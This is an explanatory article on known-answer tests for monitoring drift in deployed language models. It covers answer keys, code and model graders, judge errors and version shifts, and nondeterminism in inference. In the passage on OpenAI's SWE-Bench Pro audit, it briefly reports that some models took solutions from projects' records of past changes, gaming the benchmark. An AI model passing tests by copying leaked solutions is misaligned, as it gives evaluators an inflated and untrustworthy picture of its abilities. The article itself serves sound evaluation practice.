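# Known-answer tests for language models: measuring and correcting drift in deployed systems

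## What a known-answer test of a language model is

A known-answer test gives a language model a fixed prompt whose correct answer is known in advance, then compares the model's reply with that answer. People run these tests on models already in use, such as the chat assistant on a bank's website, and repeat them a day or a week later. Each run shows whether the system answers correctly at that time, and comparing runs shows whether its answers have changed.

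Known-answer tests are needed because most organisations that use language models rent them from a provider, which may alter a model without changing its name. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that the model that passed its safety tests on release day may therefore not be the one running a month later. Evidence of a change has to come from outside the model, because the parameters that may have changed also produce the model's description of itself.

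### How a language model produces a reply

A language model is a program that continues text. The text a user or an application sends it is called the prompt. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude, Anthropic's family of models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats until the reply is complete. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights, or parameters, which are set by training.

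After "17 × 23 =", a model might give "391" a probability of 97 per cent and spread the rest over wrong numbers. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one, which is almost never at a low temperature and more often at a higher one. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. On many recent models, the user cannot choose the temperature freely. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the setting out, and some values return an error. In a developers' forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user of OpenAI's gpt-5-nano quotes an error message indicating that the model accepts only the default value of 1. A tester therefore usually has to accept some randomness and measure it.

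Applications add their own text to what the user types. One example is the system prompt, which a University of Virginia glossary defines as a hidden prompt that sets the rules for the whole conversation, such as tone, role or safety limits. Many models also generate reasoning tokens before they answer. OpenAI's models generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, which the customer pays for but does not see. An effort setting controls how much the model reasons.

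Programs reach a model through an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves it. Each request carries the prompt, any settings and the name of a model. The name may be an alias, which the provider can redirect to a newer model. OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, records that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. A pinned model version is a name that the provider promises to tie to one fixed model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to keeping the weights and configuration behind an existing model ID unchanged and releasing any new version under a new ID.

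Pinning a model version only postpones change, because providers retire old versions. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that it would remove several older image models (*Deprecations*). In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) say that a version of a hosted language model usually lasts twelve to eighteen months.

### From unit tests to known-answer tests

Programmers check ordinary software with unit tests. A unit test runs one small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the value it ought to have:

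```
def test_multiply():
    result = multiply(17, 23)
    assert result == 391
```

If `multiply` returns anything other than 391, the last line raises an error and the test fails. A known-answer test puts a language model in the place of the function:

```
def test_assistant_multiplies():
    reply = ask_assistant("What is 17 × 23?")
    assert "391" in reply
```

When the answer is 391, a model may correctly reply "391" or "The answer is 391", or set out the working first. Badagi and colleagues' central objection to applying software testing unaltered is that a language model has no single expected output. The tester therefore specifies either an answer or a condition that every correct answer meets. Ordinary code can check many such conditions. *Your mental model for AI testing*, from Chrome for Developers, uses the example of an application that writes company mottos. Code can check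 that a motto has no more than six words, while a second language model judges whether it suits the brand.

Two older practices use the same logic. FIPS 140-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard for cryptographic modules, requires the devices and programs that encrypt data to test themselves. In a known-answer self-test, the module runs its encryption algorithm on a stored input and compares the result with a stored output. If they differ, the module enters an error state and stops encrypting. The other practice comes from crowdsourcing, in which a company pays many strangers small sums for small tasks, such as labelling pictures. The company mixes in tasks whose answers it already knows, called gold questions, and judges each worker by their answers to these.

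A language model is more like a crowd worker than an encryption module. Encrypting a given input under a given key has one correct output, so a single mismatch proves a fault. A good worker sometimes makes mistakes, and a bad one may get the gold questions right without doing the rest of the work properly. *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini) describes an attack in which colluding workers defeat the check, partly because the set of gold questions is limited in size. A small, fixed set of prompts for a language model has the same weakness if the answers get into the model's training data.

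### A bank's assistant and its five tests

A hypothetical bank has a chat assistant that answers customers from a fee schedule, which the application supplies with each question. The schedule lists a $25 fee for an outgoing international transfer but doesn't mention a fee for closing an account. The bank writes five tests.

| Test | Prompt | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | What is 17 × 23? | 391 |
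| Fee | What does an outgoing international transfer cost? | $25 |
| Format | Give the transfer fee as JSON with the fields "amount" and "currency". | Valid JSON (a common data format) with exactly those two fields |
| Privacy | What is the balance of my neighbour Anna Berg's account? | A refusal that reveals no balance |
| Missing fact | What does it cost to close an account? | An admission that the schedule does not give this fee, and no invented figure |

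The five tests together form a suite. The grader is whatever decides whether a reply passes, which can be a string match, a program, a person or another model. The pass rate is the share of graded replies that pass. The results of one run become the baseline for the next.

The arithmetic test's answer will never go out of date, but the test needs no document, so it can pass even when the part of the application that supplies the fee schedule is broken. The fee test checks that part, but its answer key must be updated whenever the bank changes its charges. The bank cannot list the acceptable replies to the privacy and missing-fact tests in advance, so it has to state a condition that a reply must meet.

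A real suite is larger, though not always by much. *Unit Tests for LLMs* (Fisher, 2026) describes a suite of 28 scenarios for an assistant that gives career advice in cybersecurity. Fisher sends the prompts to the live application, including its document search and safeguards, so that any failure in the test is one that users would meet.

### Drift, chance and the operator's own edits

The fee test can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday even if the assistant has not changed. If an unchanged assistant answers the fee question correctly nine times in ten, and the runs are independent, two runs will disagree 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1, because either run may be the one that fails).

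Some authors call this scatter drift. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gave two models each prompt twenty or thirty times, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and calls the variation that appears under these ordinary conditions "behavioural drift". Kaplan uses "drift" for a change in a model's stable tendencies and treats the scatter between runs as noise. Kaplan's usage is better for monitoring a deployed system, because scatter calls for more samples while a lasting change calls for a repair. Drift here therefore means a systematic change in a deployed system's behaviour between two times. Kaplan measures how much apparent drift chance alone produces with a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between the samples is noise, because the true difference is zero.

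The bank's own staff may also have caused Tuesday's failure, perhaps by deleting the line about consulting the fee schedule when they shortened the system prompt on Monday evening. When an edit breaks something that used to work, software engineers call it a regression. A regression is as systematic as drift, but the bank knows when it made the edit and can undo it.

The timing of the runs helps to separate failures caused by code changes from those with other causes. In Fisher's design, the suite runs whenever a developer proposes a code change, to catch the team's own regressions before they reach users. It also runs every week to catch problems that arise without a code change, such as those caused by a new model version or altered reference documents. When Fisher wrote, in June 2026, both automatic runs were still switched off while the code settled, so this was a plan with no results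 yet. Badagi and colleagues add a rule for teams that move to a new model and improve their prompts in the same week. The team should first test the new model with the old prompts, and rewrite the prompts only once those results are steady. Otherwise nobody can tell which change caused a failure.

### Where a change can arise

The bank's chat window depends on the model's weights, the serving layer that runs them, and the product layer the bank has built around them. A change in any of these can change whether a test passes.

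The most obvious cause is new weights, which arrive when a provider retrains a model or points an alias at a newer one, or when a business trains a model further on its own material. Kaplan stresses that a change in the weights can change behaviour anywhere, including on tasks unrelated to the reason for the update. An update meant to make replies friendlier could make the bank's model return invalid JSON. Badagi and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant told to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update, it occasionally ignores the instruction. No error appears, and weeks pass before anyone notices the pattern.

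The serving layer is the hardware and software that run the weights and route requests to them. According to Anthropic, the parts that can change while the weights stay fixed include the request router, safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) and the logic that picks tokens. The company says an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause if a pinned model starts to behave differently. For instance, a stricter safety classifier could block the bank's harmless fee question even though no weights had changed. A provider can also store the same weights at lower numerical precision to reduce running costs. It is debatable whether that changes the weights or only how they run, but the customer sees the same behavior either way.

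The product layer consists of the instructions, settings, retrieved documents and program code that surround the model in an application. Many applications search a collection of documents and put what they find into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Badagi and colleagues point out that this can fail in two independent ways. The search may fetch the wrong document, which the model then reproduces accurately, or the search may fetch the right document and the model fail to use it. A tester cannot tell from the final answer alone which happened.

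Settings can change without anyone editing them. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium reasoning effort, and Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high. A program that doesn't specify effort will therefore run one level higher after switching from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic, the request still succeeds, and the difference shows up only in cost, speed and results.

The bank can narrow down the cause of a failed fee test by sending the question directly to the provider's endpoint, with the fee schedule pasted into the prompt and the settings specified explicitly. If the model reliably answers $25, the fault is probably in the product layer. If this bare request used to work and now fails, the fault is probably in the weights or the serving layer. An outsider can seldom tell which, because both are behind the same endpoint. If the bank has pinned the model version, the serving layer is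 more likely to be the cause, but only to the extent that the bank trusts the provider's promise to keep the weights fixed.

### "Has it changed?" and "is it right?"

Kaplan observes that before a laboratory trusts a scale, it weighs the same object twice to check that the readings agree, and weighs a 100-gram standard to check that the reading is correct. A scale that always reads five grams heavy passes the first check and fails the second, but it can still be used to detect that a parcel has gained twenty grams.

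Testing whether a language model has changed requires a baseline, and testing whether it is right requires an answer key. People often confuse the two tests. If the bank's assistant has read the wrong row of the fee schedule since launch and answers $15 every time, comparing its replies with last week's will never reveal the error, but checking them against the answer key will. If the assistant used to reply "$25" and now writes a paragraph of explanation that ends in "$25", it has changed but is still right. A string match on "$25" passes both replies, so a record of passes and failures would not show the change.

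The two questions also differ in how much a model judge's biases affect the answer. Kaplan argues that these biases largely cancel when the same judge scores replies from before and after a change, unless the change affects only things the judge fails to notice. The biases do not cancel when the judge has to decide whether a single reply is correct.

The reliability of a correctness score also depends on the answer key and the grader. One of Fisher's tests asked for the key roles in cybersecurity. A model judge gave the reply full marks, but a keyword check found only one of the eight terms on its list, and the average of the two scores, 0.56, was a fail. Fisher reread the reply and decided that it named broad categories of work where a career adviser would have named actual jobs, although at first the answer had seemed good and the test bad. Both the keyword list and the judge were wrong.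 Fisher's remedy was to rewrite the test before fixing the product.

A model can answer correctly and still fail a known-answer test if the answer key is out of date. If the bank raises its transfer fee to $30 and updates the schedule, an assistant that correctly answers $30 will fail the fee test until the key is updated too. A failure shows only that the reply and the key disagree, so whoever investigates it should check the key's date before blaming the model.

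## Writing the tests and grading the answers

A failed test means more when the test was built carefully. Building one takes five steps: choosing a behaviour, writing a prompt that calls for it, deciding the correct answer, choosing a grader, and trying the finished test on replies of known quality. The last step is easy to skip, but it would expose many of the faults described below.

### Choosing a behaviour and writing the prompt

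"Answers fee questions well" is too broad a behaviour to test, because a failure could have many different causes. A failure is easier to diagnose when the test covers something narrower, such as "quotes the transfer fee listed in the schedule". Chrome for Developers' *Run evaluations* recommends 10 to 30 handwritten inputs for checks that code can grade, and about 30 for checks that need a model judge. Its example set of 30 contains eight ordinary requests, 16 awkward ones with typos or missing context, and six hostile ones.

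*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a test-writing scheme that predates chat assistants. It was designed for models that did a single narrow job, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative. The tester lists the capabilities the job requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, modelled on the unit test. A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" can generate many of these examples, including "I didn't love the food". An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.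 For example, adding "You are lame" to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

In November 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The three services failed on 90 to 100 per cent of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Swapping place names changed the output of Google's service in 20.8 per cent of cases, and adding a negative phrase raised its sentiment score in 34.6 per cent. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those who didn't and found almost three times as many bugs. The services have since changed, but the test types remain useful. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's input changes, such as typos and synonyms, for testing large language models.

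The bank could write one test of each type for its transfer fee:

| Type | What the tester sends | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "What does an outgoing international transfer cost?" | The reply gives $25 |
| Invariance | The same question, then "How much do you charge to wire money abroad?" | Both replies give the same fee |
| Directional expectation | The same question twice, the second time with a test copy of the schedule that lists $40 | The fee in the second reply is higher |

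The invariance test needs no answer key, but an assistant that answers $15 both times will pass it. The bank has a key, so it should also check both replies against it. The directional test can catch a fault that the other two miss, such as an assistant copying $25 from an old example in the system prompt instead of reading the schedule. Rewordings of one question tend to pass or fail together, so the bank learns less from five of them than from five separate tests.

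### How answer keys go wrong

Some questions have more than one reading. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?". The answer key was written as if the person wanted to know who played the girl in the 2003 film, but the model replied that the boy and girl have no names, which answers a more obvious reading. The bank has the same problem if it asks what "a transfer" costs, because a transfer may be domestic or international, incoming or outgoing. The bank can make the prompt more precise or, if customers do write that vaguely, keep the wording and count a request for clarification as correct.

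Other questions have several right answers, and the key lists only some. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) checked a judge that compared 624 answers with reference answers. The judge wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the key is therefore good evidence that a reply is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence of an error.

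Recorded answers can also go out of date. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, although India has since overtaken it. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined the time-sensitive questions in five popular question sets and found that between 24 and 64 per cent of the recorded answers were out of date by July 2025. These figures are approximate, because the automated fact-finder used in the study was right in only about 90 per cent of the cases that people checked. GPT-4o-mini's scores were affected most. It was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17 to 24 per cent of the time-sensitive questions. A team's pass rate could therefore fall when it moves to a model with more current knowledge.

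The bank can avoid this by having the test read its key from the same fee schedule that the application uses, so that both change together. But the test will then miss a typing error in the schedule, so someone on staff still has to confirm the figure whenever it changes.

Some answer keys are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, cites a study that found annotation errors in 62 per cent of a sample of tasks in which models turn questions into database queries. The same study collected answers that a grader had marked wrong and found that 16.4 per cent of them were right.

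### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Professionally built test sets have these faults too. SWE-Bench Pro's programming tasks, 731 of them public, come from the histories of real software projects. A model reads a description of a feature and writes code that must pass hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for the older SWE-bench Verified. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July.

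OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives the reasons. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, hidden tests and past attempts by models, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. Two separate reviews then covered those 286. In one, AI agents with access to the project's code ran tests and examined failed attempts, several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of all 731). In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1 per cent).

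OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds, each of which the bank could easily reproduce:

| Fault | In SWE-Bench Pro | In the bank's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | Rejects working code over a detail that the prompt never specified | The key "$25" rejects "25 dollars" |
| Underspecified prompt | Leaves out a requirement that the hidden tests check | The prompt asks for JSON without naming the fields, and the grader requires "amount" and "currency" |
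| Low-coverage test | Passes an incomplete solution | The grader checks that the JSON is valid but ignores the amount |
| Misleading prompt | Points to behaviour that the tests reject | The prompt asks for the fee in cents, and the key is in dollars |

One task asked for code that formats a table of contents. The prompt's example had one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the prompt exactly would fail.

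The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 27.4 per cent of the tasks are broken, only 72.6 per cent are sound, so the top score must include passes on broken tasks. Low-coverage tests probably account for some of these passes, and copying may account for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

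The true share of broken tasks could be higher than either review found, because neither covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the company's earlier audit found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 tasks. The rate for all 500 tasks is probably lower, because the audit covered only tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Reading failures is an efficient way to find tests that are too strict, but it misses tests that are too lax, because those let wrong answers pass.

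A broken test that fails every time can't detect change, but it doesn't raise false alarms either. A test that depends on a trivial detail, such as whether there are one or two spaces, is worse for monitoring because a harmless change in the model's style can flip its result.

### Grading with code

Code grades the same reply the same way every time, costs almost nothing to run, and can be inspected. Choosing the grading rule is harder than it looks. The bank could grade its fee test by exact match, by searching for "$25" anywhere in the reply, or by parsing, which means extracting one part of the reply and comparing only that part with the correct answer. In this example, the parser takes the last number in the reply and checks that it equals 25.

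| Reply | Correct? | Exact match | Contains "$25" | Last number is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| It costs 25 dollars. | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| It costs $250. | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| It used to be $25 but is now $35. | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| It costs $25, so sending $1,000 takes $1,025 from your account. | Yes | Fail | Pass | Fail |

None of the three rules gets all five replies right. The choice of parser can even change a study's conclusion. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models had to say whether mathematical claims were true. When the original parser found no clearly marked answer, it took the last "true" or "false" anywhere in the reply. A stricter rule, which counted only clearly marked answers, changed the base model's apparent performance and therefore the conclusion about whether further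 training had improved the model. The researchers also checked the replies that the stricter rule recorded as giving no verdict, and found that the model had not finished any of them.

In published tests, rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in mathematics at least 99 per cent of the answers they pass are right, but they pass only 86 to 93 per cent of the right answers. On general-science questions they pass 35 to 58 per cent of the right answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5 per cent were correct. *TinyV* (2025) identifies language differences as the main cause of such rejections, particularly where the answer or the key contains words as well as symbols. Differences in formatting and notation are also common causes. Checkers sometimes pass wrong answers too, and one accepted any answer that was off by one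 if the correct number was 10,000 or more.

An executable check runs or measures the output instead of comparing its wording. Code can validate JSON, run a program a model has written, or calculate whether two colours contrast enough to be legible. The bank could do this for its fee test by requesting JSON and checking that the "amount" field equals 25. This avoids most problems with phrasing, but customers do not ask for JSON, and an assistant that passes in that format might still answer an ordinary question incorrectly.

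Another option is to score how closely a reply resembles a reference answer, for example by counting shared words. This can work for translations, but it works poorly for factual answers. If the reference is "The transfer fee is $25", the wrong reply "The transfer fee is $35" shares four of its five words, while the correct reply "You'd pay twenty-five dollars" shares none. Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) add in *LMUnit* that comparison with a reference fails on open-ended questions, which have no single correct reply.

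### Written criteria and the people who write them

Code can check that the reply to the bank's missing-fact test contains no dollar amount, but it cannot easily check that the reply states that the fee is missing from the schedule, because there are too many ways to phrase this. A model judge can check for that statement if its prompt contains the question, the reply and a written criterion.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues call such criteria natural language unit tests. They split the vague question of whether a reply is good into specific ones, such as "Does the reply say that the schedule omits this fee?" and "Does it avoid giving a figure?" Their model, LMUnit, scores a reply on each criterion. In one of their experiments, 15 annotators chose between pairs of replies to 20 questions. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.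 Annotators without guidance reached a kappa of only 0.04, while those who first answered four to eight specific questions about the replies reached 0.52. In another study, 16 developers identified an average of 7.4 kinds of error with LMUnit and 3.2 with an ordinary model judge.

These results come from the company that built LMUnit. Agreement also does not prove correctness, since people who follow the same checklist will tend to agree even if it omits something important. Who writes the criteria matters too. In the annotation experiment, experienced annotators wrote them for each question. Criteria that a model wrote for individual questions worked less well than a fixed general set, especially on harder examples. Chrome for Developers recommends a separate criterion for each test, based partly on mistakes that testers and users have seen. In its example, a company is described only as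 "Gym", and the judge should pass a generic fitness motto but fail one that invents a speciality such as yoga.

People often find out what they want only when they see replies that lack it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build graders for a prompt that extracted names from 100 tweets. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two participants at first failed any reply that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. One participant did not want the hashtag "#Nike" extracted at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol, but the tool they were using wrote the same code for both.

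Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, meaning a change in the grader's standard rather than in the system under test. Their study had only nine participants, but the finding is a real difficulty for known-answer tests, which require someone to settle the answer in advance. That is easy for 17 × 23, but for a written criterion the tester has to write a draft, grade some real replies, and revise the wording before making it final. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. If the criterion changes later, the tester must regrade the stored baseline replies under the new wording, or the two runs will not be comparable.

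Most participants wanted code to check format, length and fixed phrases, partly because they could read and correct the code. They found model judges harder to trust.

### How often model judges are wrong

Model judges grade much more consistently when they have the answer key. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive model configurations grade answers to Taiwanese examination questions. On a scale where 1 means the choice of judge makes no difference, reliability was 0.888 when the judges had the official answer and 0.628 when they had only the question. They also gave higher marks without the official answer. Removing the detailed marking criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. No people graded these answers, so the reliability figures measure only how closely the judges agreed with one another.

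A judge may not follow the answer key it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones, and the judges became much less reliable because their verdicts tended to reflect what they had learned in training. Common changes to the prompt did not solve the problem. The bank's $25 fee is too obscure to conflict much with what a judge has learned, but a key that records a recent change in the law might conflict with it if the judge's training data contained only the old rule.

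A judge can be too strict or too lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's legal answers with those of human raters who had the official answers. The two agreed on 88.3 per cent of the answers. The judge wrongly failed 10.8 per cent, some of which were accurate but incomplete, and wrongly passed 0.9 per cent. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a policy assistant for students, an application much like the bank's, and found the judge more lenient than human raters. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge, GPT-5.4, gave an average correctness score of 1.442, and the human raters gave 1.240. Their agreement on individual replies was slight, with a kappa of 0.144. A team therefore has to measure its own judge's error rate instead of relying on one reported for another judge.

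Stronger models make better judges on some tasks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges, all released by March 2026. On a benchmark with objectively correct verdicts, agreement with the labels ranged from 64.5 per cent for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen 3 8B and one other judge gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs but strongly favoured replies in one of the two positions.

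Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested five judges on yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and health advice, and found that they were 70 to 81 per cent accurate. Across all the tasks, the language models repeated 96.0 per cent of the wrong verdicts that one judge had given with most confidence. They would have repeated about 50 per cent if their errors had been independent.

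Some apparent judge errors are errors in the labels. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), reviewers examined 25 cases in which a judge seemed to have flagged a sound answer, and they found no false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a real error other than the planted one recorded in the label. In two cases the label was mistaken, and one case was unclear.

Simple algebra shows what judge error does to a pass rate. Let *p* be the share of replies that are right, *a* the share of right replies that the judge fails, and *b* the share of wrong replies that it passes. Then:

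observed pass rate = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

In *Beyond Case Law*, human raters accepted 72.0 per cent of the answers. The judge failed 15.0 per cent of those and passed 3.2 per cent of the rest, which gives an observed pass rate of 62.1 per cent. If the true share fell by 10 points and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the observed rate would fall by only 10 × (1 − 0.150 − 0.032), or about 8.2 points, so the drift would look smaller than it was. A change in the judge's error rates can also produce apparent drift. If the judge instead began to fail 25 per cent of the answers that humans accept, the observed rate would drop by 7.2 points with no change in how many answers were right.

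### Trying the test on good and bad replies

Before using a grader, a tester can check it with replies that are clearly good or clearly bad. Lin used blank answer sheets, which scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers, which averaged 0.990 of full marks. This detects a badly broken grader, but most real errors involve less obvious cases. For the bank's missing-fact test, a useful bad reply of this kind would be "Closing an account is free." The claim isn't in the schedule, but a code check for invented figures would pass it because it contains no dollar amount.

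Fisher's suite for the cybersecurity careers assistant runs in Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, and combines code checks with criteria for a model judge. In an early trial of the suite, 80 per cent of the tests failed, but none produced an error. An error means that the test did not run properly, perhaps because a login failed, and is not evidence about the quality of the answers. Since all the tests ran properly, the failures were worth reading.

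One test asked what a security operations centre (SOC) analyst does. It looked for the words "monitor" and "incident", which almost any good answer will contain, and the reply passed with 0.96. The test on key roles in cybersecurity used the same design with a worse list, requiring at least four of eight terms, such as "Pentest" and "GRC". The reply contained only one, which gave it a keyword score of 0.125. This counted as much as the judge's score of 1.0, so the reply failed with 0.56.

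The judge's criterion was too loose. It required well-described roles, and the seven broad categories of the NICE Framework, a US classification of cybersecurity work, met it. The product was at fault for not naming particular jobs, such as Systems Authorization, but Fisher set that standard only after reading the reply, much as the participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues did.

Averaging the keyword and judge scores made the result harder to interpret. With a pass mark of 0.75, which Fisher suggests as a starting point, a reply containing all eight keywords would pass even if the judge gave it only 0.5. Chrome for Developers lets a serious fault override the other scores, so a toxic motto scores zero even if it suits the brand. The bank needs the same rule for privacy, so that a reply revealing a neighbour's balance fails however helpful it is. It can report the result of each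 other check separately.

For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) instead passes every exact match and sends only the other answers to the judge. This makes sense where exact matching rarely passes a wrong answer but often rejects a right one. It would not have helped with the question about key roles, because the judge would have passed the vague reply that the keyword check rejected.

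### When the judge changes

A model judge is itself a deployed model, so its provider can update or retire it. Kaplan's argument that a judge's biases largely cancel in a before-and-after comparison holds only if the judge stays the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no robust gain in accuracy from one MiniMax release to the next, so a newer judge is not necessarily more accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates in essay grading and found that each changed how severely the judge marked. The direction of the change was inconsistent, even within one provider's models. A new scoring prompt can have a similar effect on the same model. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated such a change by instructing the same judge to choose the lower score when unsure between two.

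Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. The new Gemma was stricter on a specially built set, but on ordinary proposals the effect was smaller and may have been chance. The new Mistral gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score but still wrote comments specific to each one, so reading only the comments would not have revealed the problem.

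Each kind of change needs a different response. Zhang and Yang propose giving a new judge about 200 trial gradings of a fixed set that includes sound and flawed items before it scores anything important. If its scores bunch on one value, the team should not use it. If its ranking of the items differs from the old judge's by more than repeated runs of one version differ from each other, the team has to rescore its old material with the new judge. If only the general level of the scores has moved, adjusting them is enough. Zhang and Yang set the exact thresholds after seeing part of their data, although the same rule then gave the matching diagnosis for two later pairs of judges. For a judge that only passes or fails replies, the equivalent of Mistral's collapse would be to pass everything, which would appear as an improvement on a chart of pass rates.

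The bank can keep its trial replies for this purpose, and it should store the assistant's full replies as well as the results. Suppose the pass rate was 92 per cent last month and is 84 per cent now, and the judge changed in between. The bank gives last month's replies to the new judge, which passes 85 per cent of them. Seven of the eight points lost are then due to the new judge, and at most one is due to the assistant.

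## Measuring how far the answers have moved

The new judge accounted for seven points of the eight-point drop in the bank's pass rate. The remaining point may be random variation, because an unchanged model still gives different answers from one run to the next. The bank has to know how large those differences are before it can measure drift.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Most of the variation comes from sampling, the random choice of each token, so a question with two likely answers will eventually get both if it is asked enough times. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, almost every reply at a temperature of 0.7 had unique wording.

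In the same study, replies to the same prompt varied even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token and the replies should be identical. The number of distinct replies divided by the number of runs was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b. At twenty or thirty runs per prompt, that is roughly five to seven different replies from gpt-4o-mini and two or three from llama3.1-8b.

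Horace He traced the main cause in September 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In an extreme case, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A model does many additions for every token. To save time, a server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the sums. The bank's fee question can therefore get slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet hours. This usually doesn't change the reply, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and all the later text depends on that choice.

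He asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, but a string match on "Queens" would mark those eight responses wrong.

When He replaced the calculations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the open-source serving program SGLang adopted the method. The method helps organisations that run their own models, but the bank rents its model and has to use the provider's serving layer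 as it is.

Batch size isn't the only cause of variation, since the Llama model in the repeated-run study ran locally, one request at a time, and its replies still varied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect replies, particularly in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought and answer. A provider that moves a model to new processors may therefore cause real drift, because that change lasts, while changes in server load are temporary. The bank should spread its runs over the same hours of the week each time, so that it doesn't compare a quiet Sunday with a busy Monday.

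### From replies to a pass rate

Because one reply shows so little, the bank repeats each test. If *n* independent replies have a pass rate of *p*, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Nine passes in ten replies give a pass rate of 90 per cent, with a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. At the same pass rate, the standard error falls to 3.0 points with 100 replies and 1.5 points with 400. The true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate about 95 per cent of the time.

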